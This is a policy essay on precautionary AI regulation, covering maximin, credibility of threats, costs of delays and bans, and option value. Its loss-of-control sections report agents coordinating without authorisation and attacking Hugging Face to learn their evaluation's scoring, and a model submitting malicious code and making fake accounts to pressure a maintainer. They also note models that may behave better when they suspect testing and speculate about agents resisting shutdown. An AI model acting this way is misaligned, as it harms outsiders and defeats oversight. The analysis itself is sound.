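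*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators of the most advanced AI face a harder problem than Knightian uncertainty, because they cannot list what might go wrong. When regulators assess a new drug, they know that it may damage the liver and what liver damage costs, and the only thing they don't know is how often it will happen. The paper sorts harmful events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but never seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who learn only from observed events will be surprised repeatedly.

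They illustrate the point with a simple model from insurance. The total loss over a period *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*),

where *N*(*t*) is the number of harmful events and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. An insurer needs the distribution of both. Without some idea of what could happen, the insurer can't say anything about *Z*, even for a single event.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The American government already does something similar for terrorism, asking insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb at a specified street corner in Atlanta, on a specified date and time. Detailed scenarios can identify additional dangers, but they can also reduce alarm, because underwriters may find that a frightening scenario depends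 on several unlikely steps.

This process can't reach events that nobody has imagined, but a regulator can know the possible outcomes without knowing every route to disaster. If the regulator defines the worst case by its size, for example as more than a million deaths from any cause involving AI, the list of outcomes is complete. The regulator can then state the problem for maximin, but solving it also requires knowing how bad the worst case would be after each precaution. Testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons reduces one danger but does nothing about a danger that nobody has thought of.

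### What makes a threat realistic

Gardiner requires that the outcomes be "in some appropriate sense 'realistic'", but he does not specify the sense. A regulator needs some such limit to exclude dangers like the strangelet. But as Phillips-Robins objected, setting a minimum probability would require a probability estimate, which the regulator lacks. A workable threshold therefore has to rely on other kinds of evidence.

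One sign that a catastrophe is credible is a known mechanism. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complains that writers usually describe extinction from AI in vague terms, without saying how present systems could lead to it. He breaks each danger down into a hazard, such as a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, an event, such as the release of a pathogen, and a consequence, such as mass deaths. This shows which steps lack evidence. But adding steps can make a story more persuasive even though each one makes the whole sequence less likely. The strangelet disaster feared from particle colliders also had a mechanism, but physicists could dismiss it because cosmic rays have struck the Moon at high energies for billions of years without destroying it.

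Partial precedents are a second kind of evidence. Besides the cases already mentioned, Tokson points to invasive species that wiped out native ones, companies that stray from their owners' goals, and an AI system that learned to appear inactive while researchers were watching. He concedes that none of these is the same as an AI catastrophe. They show that each part of such a catastrophe can happen, but not whether the parts would ever happen together.

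Expert agreement is the easiest test to apply, but also the easiest to misuse. The Delphi panel's average estimate was at least 5% for each of the 24 risks, even with precautions. Those risks include discrimination and loss of privacy, which are serious harms but have no obvious way of causing a million deaths or a comparable disaster within five years. Because all 24 pass, the test can't separate credible threats from the rest. The experts' concern counts for more when they can point to a mechanism or a precedent.

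A reasonable threshold combines these tests. A threat is credible if somebody can describe a route to it, people have observed the early steps, and nothing known would reliably block the later ones. The regulator then has to apply this threshold to a catastrophe of a particular size. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because even a disaster that killed billions would leave survivors. An argument that AI could cause extinction needs a further mechanism that reaches everyone.

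### Misuse for weapons

Weapons that cause mass death already exist. States have built biological weapons, a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people. How much AI adds to the danger remains uncertain. Chin wrote in September 2025 that there were no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. On that evidence, the main danger is that AI could help more people do what a few specialists can already do.

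Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study in which teams played attackers and planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model. The model made little difference to how viable their plans were. Because AI has improved enormously since then, and planning an attack doesn't require building a working weapon, the study gives little reassurance about current models and little evidence that they are dangerous.

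Experts do not rank this danger clearly. The Delphi panel put it in the same category as cyberattacks, so the panel's 21% can't be divided between the two. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often named AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon came lower, alongside transport accidents. The ranking for an event with a million deaths might be quite different.

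The incidents of 2026 are barely relevant to this question because they involved software attacking software, and neither required anyone to obtain materials or work in a laboratory.

### Major cyberattack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People have therefore observed the whole mechanism of an attack by AI agents on a real company, and such an attack is no longer speculative.

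The same month, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said that no harm resulted. The test ran with the model's safeguards against cyberattacks turned off, so the incident is good evidence of what the model can do but weaker evidence of what customers would see in ordinary use.

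The size of the possible damage is less clear. Reported losses from cyber-enabled crime to the Federal Bureau of Investigation were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These are totals for a huge number of separate crimes, whereas a single attack that cost $100 billion would cause almost five times as much damage as all the crimes reported in 2025.

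Such an attack would probably have to disable something many people depend on, such as payments or electricity, and keep it disabled. Only a long failure of power, water or medical care would kill people on a large scale. A regulator can't learn from either July incident how hard it would be to cause such a failure, because a platform for sharing models is too different from a power grid. A cyberattack could cause extinction only by setting off some other process, because people can survive without computers.

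### Loss of human control

The break-in at Hugging Face was also a failure of control, and it is the best evidence so far of how such a failure might begin. The independent evaluator METR examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This supports an old argument in AI safety that a system can do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, without any hostility to people.

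When the UK institute's researchers replayed their test and told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. A model that can recognise harm may therefore still cause it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they suspected they were being observed.

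AI agents have now left a restricted environment, coordinated without permission and attacked outsiders. For a lasting loss of control, they would also have to keep running after their developers tried to stop them. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has suggested they might do this by earning money, buying their own computing power and spreading across networks. The July incident did not go that far, and Kapoor and Narayanan stress that the agents were bad at hiding what they had done. The agents were also pursuing a narrow aim during a test, and it is unclear whether such agents would cooperate for months on something much harder.

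*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Saeri and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about thirty governments, includes catastrophic loss of control among the threats it lists. This shows that the danger is a respectable subject of study, but neither Christiano's statement nor the threat's inclusion in the report provides a probability.

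A regulator cannot calculate the probability of AI catastrophe by counting small incidents, as scientists can for asteroid impacts. A permanent loss of control depends on further steps beyond a break-in, and those steps may prove easy or impossible. The regulator would also need to know how often agents could have broken out but did not, and no public body records this.

### Verdicts on the three harms

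A major cyberattack comes closest to having a usable probability. Attacks are frequent, police and insurers count them, and forecasts can soon be checked. For losses up to tens of billions of dollars, the uncertainty is bounded and a regulator can rely on expected value. A single loss of $100 billion is also credible, although there is much less evidence for its probability. A million deaths is possible but depends on a long failure of essential services that nobody has shown AI could cause. Extinction by cyberattack alone does not pass the threshold. Limited maximin is therefore of little use here, except perhaps for attacks on the systems that keep people alive.

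Misuse of AI for weapons is credible at a much larger scale. The mechanism is known, and natural pandemics show that disease can kill millions. But a regulator does not know how many people would try to use AI to make such weapons, or how much it would improve their chances of success. For an attack that killed a million people, the uncertainty is Knightian or close to it, so both conditions hold. The claim that an attack could kill everyone needs a separate argument, because some people might escape infection or survive it.

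Loss of control has the least usable probability. Informed estimates run from a fraction of 1% to 70%, a range that includes the break-even points for both testing and a ban in the invented case. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to raise the lowest estimates, but they don't establish by how much. There is also some ignorance, since people are still discovering ways agents might escape correction. Credibility is therefore the deciding condition. A lasting loss of control meets the credibility threshold, because people have observed the early steps and nobody has shown that existing safeguards would stop the later ones. The further claim that humanity would then die out rests mainly on analogy and expert concern.

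A regulator can use the rule without settling that further claim. Suppose the worst credible case were a lasting loss of control that people survived, and the regulator valued it at −500 in the invented table instead of −1000. If testing worked as well as the table assumes, it would still reduce the worst loss from 500 to 150 and give up at most 10.

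## What precaution costs and what restriction puts at risk

Sunstein thinks regulators should not follow maximin if doing so would bring extremely significant losses. Whether AI precaution would bring such losses depends on the precaution. Proposals since 2025 range from extra filters on a single model to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the losses they would bring differ enormously.

### Five measures and their prices

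In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company had not established that the model needed them but, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, could not rule this out. The safeguards were meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers a developer sets in training.

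To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for a narrow range of dangerous material and block it. The company described the extra computing as "moderate" and admitted that the classifiers might occasionally block legitimate questions. To prevent theft, it used more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the model's weights, and the company limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that copying a file as large as the weights would take a long time. Anthropic did not give a dollar cost, but customers could still use the model, and the company could relax the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

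Giving the government access to AI models before release delays them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an American executive order of June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework to let officials examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. If a new model would earn $10 billion a year (an invented figure), waiting the full 30 days would postpone about $820 million of sales. In practice the government went beyond the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them again until 1 July. The cost of such a scheme depends on how officials use their other powers as well as on the 30-day limit.

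Dario Amodei proposes a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlines a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The waiting period would not itself stop the developer from selling the new model, so customers would lose little at first, but they would wait longer for later models.

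Two estimates of that delay come from forecasting models built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. He estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is modest because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the one being held back. Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain, and because both estimates rely on the same group's work, their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

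Anthropic has already tried smaller delays. It promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research, and it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continued. A precaution can put a company that adopts it alone at a serious disadvantage even when it places little burden on society. A law that applied to all the leading developers would remove much of that disadvantage.

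Critics object that these measures impose little burden because they achieve little. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would not add that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but would make it longer.

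Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The burden depends on how long approval takes and how often the regulator refuses it. A decision within 30 days would burden a developer about as much as 30 days of government access, but a refusal could keep a model off the market for years. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power too, though he doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

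A halt forgoes whatever the forbidden systems would have achieved while it lasts. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project wrote and recommends, humanity instead delays superintelligence until 2040.

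| Measure | Delay | Other known costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards | None reported | "Moderate" extra computing, some blocked questions |
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days per model | Postponed sales |
| Wait before using a model in AI research | About 2 to 5 months to major milestones | Competitive disadvantage if a company acts alone |
| Approval before release | As long as approval takes | Loss of any model the regulator refuses |
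| Halt | Years, or permanent | All gains from the systems it forbids |

### Which measures experts expect to work

Even a precaution that sacrifices little is useless if it has no effect. In early 2025, RAND researchers asked 24 American experts on AI technology and policy to assess 11 kinds of measure that might give developers a reason to reduce catastrophic risk. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports little optimism about most of them. Over three rounds of questions, the experts became more sceptical that most of the measures were feasible.

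They thought the most promising measures were incentives for developers to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They thought mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. Anthropic's safeguards are close to the measures they preferred, while compulsory approval and a halt resemble those they rated lowest.

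This ranking seems to support limited maximin, because the cheapest measures rank highest. But the experts judged whether measures were desirable and feasible as well as whether they would change developers' behaviour, so a strict rule could score badly because Congress seemed unlikely to pass it. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Less than two years later, members of Congress have put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, though none has become law. The experts also answered well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

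The developers most likely to cause a catastrophe may be the least likely to adopt voluntary standards. Romanosky and colleagues suggest improving the softer measures with well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangers. They do not estimate how much any measure would reduce the chance of catastrophe. The closest estimate comes from Saeri and colleagues' panel, whose members thought pragmatic precautions would roughly halve that chance.

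### Miracles and wonders

Maximin ignores the best outcomes, which matters most when they are extraordinary. In his 2020 article, Sunstein calls technologies with a low or unknown chance of an extraordinarily high payoff "moonshots" and "miracles", and suggests that miracles may be the mirror image of worst-case scenarios. If so, a regulator who takes an unquantified chance of disaster seriously has no obvious reason to ignore an unquantified chance of a miracle.

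In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (2020), the legal scholar Arden Rowell uses the term "wonders" for best-case outcomes such as curing cancer, eradicating mosquito-borne diseases and colonising other planets. She argues that because policy can make wonders more or less likely, policymakers should analyse them as carefully as they now analyse catastrophes. She does not think they should worry less about catastrophes.

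Like Sunstein, Rowell thinks people mind losses more than missed gains, and she attributes the neglect of wonders partly to this loss aversion. Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to count both gains and losses. But analysts have to choose which effects to identify and quantify, and Rowell argues that they systematically leave out extremely large benefits.

However, as Rowell notes, catastrophes make people poorer and sicker, wonders make them richer and healthier, and money matters more to people who have less of it. A regulator can therefore reasonably give more weight to a large economic loss than to an equally large gain. Suppose, for example, that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. An even chance of doubling or halving their income would then raise their expected income by 25% but leave their expected welfare unchanged.

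This reasoning is much weaker for medicine, because extra years of healthy life don't lose value the way extra money does. Medical progress is therefore the strongest example of what people might lose if AI is restricted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), his first call for slower development, Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so his forecast deserves some caution, but a delay of a few years clearly could matter to patients.

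### Counting the deaths from delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate what people already alive would lose from delay. He compares AI development to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people who decline to play it are safe.

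His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

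(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the assumed gain is so large, and nobody has yet observed any such gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 years instead of 40, launching would increase life expectancy only if *x* was below 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67%.

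The model also counts only average years of life, which leads to conclusions few people would accept. It would favour a policy certain to kill 97% of humanity if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years per person. People who reject that policy care about something besides the average, such as how years of life are distributed or whether those who die have consented. They may also care whether humanity survives. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online he warned that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

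Bostrom's model of timing is more useful to most regulators, who are deciding when, or how carefully, to allow a technology. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the initial risk is low, the best policy is usually to launch at once. As the risk rises, the best delay gets longer, but it typically stays below ten years unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. The best delay is shorter when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best policy is never to launch.

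Bostrom assumes that people's risk of death stays constant until superintelligence arrives. If people have 40 years left on average, a constant risk means that 2.5% die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most people are not yet old, so fewer would die during a delay of a few years than his assumption implies. More realistic death rates would therefore favour somewhat longer delays.

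Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and that a precaution postponed that day. The table uses the actual number of deaths to estimate roughly how many people would die during the delay under specific proposals, and how much each proposal would have to reduce the chance of human extinction to save that many lives. It assumes a population of 8.3 billion and uses Gould and Bostock's estimates for the two waiting periods.

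| Precaution | Delay to superintelligence | Deaths during the delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 |
| One-year halt | 1 year | 62 million | 0.75 |
| Ten-year halt | 10 years | 620 million | 7.5 |

These death counts are upper limits, because even a superintelligent system would need time to test and manufacture treatments and couldn't prevent every death. Doctors could also keep using existing AI during any of the delays. If superintelligence at first prevented only a tenth of deaths, each figure in the last two columns would be a tenth as large. Counting future generations would reduce the figures in the last column further, because extinction would also prevent those generations from living.

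Even on these generous assumptions about AI, the 60-day wait looks worthwhile for someone worried about extinction. A person who put the risk at 5% would need only to believe that the wait reduced it to 4.74%. But the same person could not justify a ten-year halt by counting the lives of people now alive, because even eliminating the 5% risk would save fewer lives than would be lost to the delay. Someone who put the risk at 25% could justify the halt if it removed almost a third of that risk.

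In many cases, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. So even his argument, the most forceful recent one against delay, allows testing and short waits.

### Defences that a restriction could weaken

Restricting dangerous abilities can also remove useful ones. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, warn that developers facing strict or unclear rules may make their models so cautious that they refuse sensitive but legitimate requests from teachers, students and researchers. Anthropic's classifiers show the same problem on a small scale. If a filter blocks a biologist working on a vaccine, it weakens a defence against the danger it was meant to reduce.

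The problem would be far worse under a halt. Amodei expects well-designed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. If a government stopped its own developers from improving their models, hospitals, banks and power companies would have to rely on older defences while attackers abroad might get better tools. Amodei's waiting period mostly avoids this, because it restricts the use of a new model in AI research but lets defenders start using it at once.

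### The race with a less careful rival

The race argument is the usual objection to slowing AI down. If one country restricts its developers and a rival doesn't, the rival may overtake it and build the most powerful systems with fewer safeguards. The worst case would still happen, and the cautious country would have less influence over it. Amodei gives a version of this argument when he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build advanced AI, so he would see an authoritarian rival's success as dangerous even if its systems worked as intended.

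The argument's weight against a measure depends on how much time the measure takes and how far ahead the cautious country is. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

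On those figures, the American site has about 14 times the capacity of the Chinese one. If American companies stopped expanding and the Chinese site doubled its capacity every year, the Chinese site would catch up in almost four years. That doubling rate is hypothetical, and a comparison of two sites is weak evidence about two countries, since a developer can spread its work across many data centres. Rivals can also gain ground with better algorithms or by stealing model weights. Still, the gap makes it hard to argue that 30 days of government testing would give China the lead.

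According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei agrees that the United States can accept some delay, because it has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

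A working agreement would greatly weaken the race argument, because the rival would stop too. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is a very small step towards a verified halt. An agreement would still not help patients who might have benefited from faster medical research.

### Concentrated power

Licensing can concentrate power by favouring companies that can afford lawyers and auditors and withstand long delays. It also gives officials influence over which companies succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor raised a related objection to limiting who can obtain powerful models. But Curl and Rozenshtein point out that spreading AI more widely can make rules harder to enforce.

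Unrestricted development may concentrate power even more. The AI Futures Project expects a race to superintelligence to end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its recommended scenario therefore combines the delay with public research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A regulator can't treat concentrated power as a risk that only restriction creates. The danger is greatest when a restriction leaves a few companies or officials in control of systems that nobody else may build or inspect.

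### The invented case with a more dangerous ban

In the invented case of the AI regulator, the ban looked safe because its worst outcome was a loss of 50, which already allowed for someone abroad building a similar system. Now suppose the foreign developer is careless and the ban has left the regulator's own country without modern defences. The ban's loss in the catastrophic state rises to 400, and the other figures stay the same.

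| Invented payoffs | AI benign | AI flawed but fixable | AI catastrophic | Worst outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permit | 100 | 40 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Test first | 90 | 60 | −150 | −150 |
| Ban | −10 | −10 | −400 | −400 |

A regulator who follows maximin now tests the system first, because −150 is the least bad of the three worst outcomes. The decision changes once the ban's worst loss exceeds 150, so the regulator doesn't need an exact figure for that loss.

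Testing is also now better than the ban in every state. A regulator using any of the five rules would reject the ban, and so would one who knew the probabilities, whatever they were.

If testing were impossible, maximin would favour the ban over permission, because the ban's worst outcome would be a loss of 400 instead of 1,000. With only the benign and catastrophic states, the break-even probability of catastrophe would rise from about 10.4% to 15.5%. In Sunstein's terms, the ban would avoid an extra loss of 600 and give up at most 110.

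The regulator has to apply the new assumption to every option. If testing took so long that the careless rival got ahead, it might also leave the country exposed. A worst loss of 450 from testing would make the ban the maximin choice again. The race argument therefore supports quick tests over slow ones, as well as tests over bans.

The larger loss must also be credible. A regulator who requires a mechanism and some observed early steps before treating an AI catastrophe as credible should require the same for a foreign takeover, a pandemic that AI would have stopped or a cure that never arrives. Foreign competition and deaths from disease easily pass this test, but it is less certain that a rival would win the AI race during a particular delay, or that one more generation of AI would cure a particular disease.

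### Which measures meet the condition

Stricter safeguards easily meet Sunstein's condition about losses because users keep nearly all the benefits of the model, rivals gain little time, and the developer can remove the safeguards if they prove unnecessary. Up to 30 days of government access also meets the condition if officials keep to the limit, but they could extend the delay if they lacked the staff to finish the tests.

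The wait of 60 to 90 days meets the condition when the feared catastrophe is extinction or a lasting loss of control. It would delay later benefits by months, and the American lead seems large enough to withstand that delay. The case is weaker for smaller disasters. If the worst case were an attack that killed a million people, a delay that caused even a twentieth of the 21 million deaths in the table would do about as much harm. A regulator worried mainly about such an attack would do better with safeguards against weapons misuse, which are less burdensome and target that danger.

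Approval before release meets the condition if the regulator must decide within a fixed, short period and give reasons for a refusal. Without a deadline, it could become a halt that nobody had openly chosen, which would be especially harmful if it held back models that could help doctors or defend computer networks.

A short halt that all the leading developers observed might meet the condition, but a halt of many years or a permanent ban on superintelligence does not. Either could mean giving up enormous medical gains, and might not prevent the worst case if rivals kept going. An international agreement could address the problem of rivals but not the lost medical gains. People who favour a long halt therefore need to argue, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that catastrophe is likely enough to justify that loss. This argument requires a judgement about probability that limited maximin was meant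 to avoid.

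## Which losses are irreversible

A regulator who delays a safe model by mistake can still allow it later, but some harms from AI would be permanent. The Rio Declaration and several other versions of the precautionary principle single out "irreversible" damage without defining it. Taken literally, the word covers everything, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and a country that delays an oil project for five years permanently loses the chance to have the oil sooner. Sunstein uses examples like these in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) to argue that people who worry about irreversible harm must mean something narrower.

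### Two meanings of irreversibility

In one sense, taken from economics, an act is irreversible if it closes off later choices. A regulator who doesn't know how bad a loss would be therefore has a reason to pay to keep the ability to prevent it. The most that ability is worth paying for is called its option value. Investors make a similar payment when they buy the right to purchase a share at a fixed price in six months. If the share is then worth less than that price, they lose only what they paid for the right.

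The other meaning, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something unique. If a species of tiger dies out, no sum of money replaces it, because people do not value tigers in the way they value money. Sunstein argues that officials misunderstand such a loss if they treat it as just another cost. He does not conclude that unique things are infinitely valuable, since people pay only limited amounts to protect a species and take only some precautions to protect their own children.

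Sunstein thinks that the option-value sense of irreversibility best fits climate change and that the uniqueness sense best fits species extinction. His *Irreversibility* (2010) extends both ideas to public health, including avian flu and the overuse of antibiotics. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses. A permanent loss of control over AI would be irreversible in the option-value sense even if everyone survived, because people could no longer correct the mistake.

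Permanence alone does not justify special precautions, since some permanent losses, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, are minor. If a loss must also be serious, permanence may be just one of the things that make a harm worse, and a separate principle for irreversible harm would add little to the principle for catastrophes. Option value does add something, because it gives regulators a reason to postpone a decision when they expect to learn more.

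### Arrow and Fisher's forest

In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators pay a premium to freeze the status quo and keep their flexibility while new information arrives.

The principle draws on Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), in which authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If they preserve the forest this year, they can still permit logging next year, but they cannot get the forest back once it is cleared. Authorities who compare only their present estimates of the value of each use will undervalue preservation, because they ignore what they may learn before next year.

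Fisher later named three conditions for this extra value. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink over time, and at least one option must be irreversible.

The argument does not forbid irreversible acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility only reduces the net benefit of development, which may still be large enough to justify going ahead at once. They also warn against adding option value as a separate benefit, because an analysis that properly allows for what people may learn later already includes it.

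### What waiting is worth

An invented example makes the calculation concrete. A developer has a new AI system, and releasing it now yields 100 if it is safe and −1000 if it is not. Waiting for a test costs 10 and reveals which it is, so the developer never releases an unsafe system, which is then worth 0 before the cost of the test. If *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous, the expected values are:

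- Release now: 100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* = 100 − 1100*p*
- Wait: 100(1 − *p*) − 10 = 90 − 100*p*

Waiting is better when 1000*p* is more than 10, so when the chance of danger is above 1%.

Few tests are that good. Suppose the test catches only half of dangerous systems. A dangerous system that passes causes a loss of 1010, with 1000 from the harm and 10 from the test. The expected value of waiting falls to 90 − 600*p*, and waiting beats immediate release only when the chance of danger is above 2%. In general, the break-even probability is 1% divided by the share of dangerous systems that the test catches.

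The developer could also shelve the system without testing it, which has a value of 0. The table shows which policy has the highest expected value at each chance of danger.

| Dangerous systems the test catches | Release now | Wait and test | Never release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | below 1% | 1% to 90% | above 90% |
| Half | below 2% | 2% to 15% | above 15% |
| One in ten | below about 9% | at no probability | above about 9% |

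With the weakest test, waiting is never the best policy. The losses from delay are as large as before, but the test provides too little information to improve the decision enough to offset them.

The option's value therefore comes only from the information gained by waiting. If the chance of danger is 5%, waiting for the perfect test has an expected value of 85. Waiting just as long without learning anything, and then releasing the system, has an expected value of 35. The information is worth the difference, 50. The OECD calls the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value".

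Maximin can give different advice. With the perfect test, the worst result of waiting is a loss of 10, so a regulator choosing between waiting and immediate release would wait under either approach. With the test that catches half, the worst result of waiting is a loss of 1,010, slightly worse than the loss of 1,000 from immediate release. Strict maximin would then favour immediate release over testing, which is absurd. Sunstein's limited rule would not support testing either, because the two worst cases are almost the same. A regulator could still defend the test by arguing that the chance of danger is between 2% and 15%, but that argument depends on a claim about probability.

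Real delays also vary in how much people learn from them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a regulator who wants to limit the monthly risk of losing control of AI without letting a rival catch up. In the main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all the developer's computing power, this would take them at least 17 months, and development can last no more than 30 months. If their research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the regulator could not meet both goals. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so the regulator would have to commit to both goals without knowing whether they were compatible.

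### When people learn only by using the technology

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone cut down the forest, but sometimes development is the only way to get it. An oil company, for example, may have to drill a few wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, though they think such cases are unusual when the uncertainty is about environmental harm. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of forest plants without clearing the forest. Even when development is the only way to learn, a small amount may reveal most of what people need to know.

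Gans (2024) applies this reasoning to AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If harms appear only when people use a system, faster adoption can be better because society discovers the harms sooner. The argument is stronger if society can then stop using the system.

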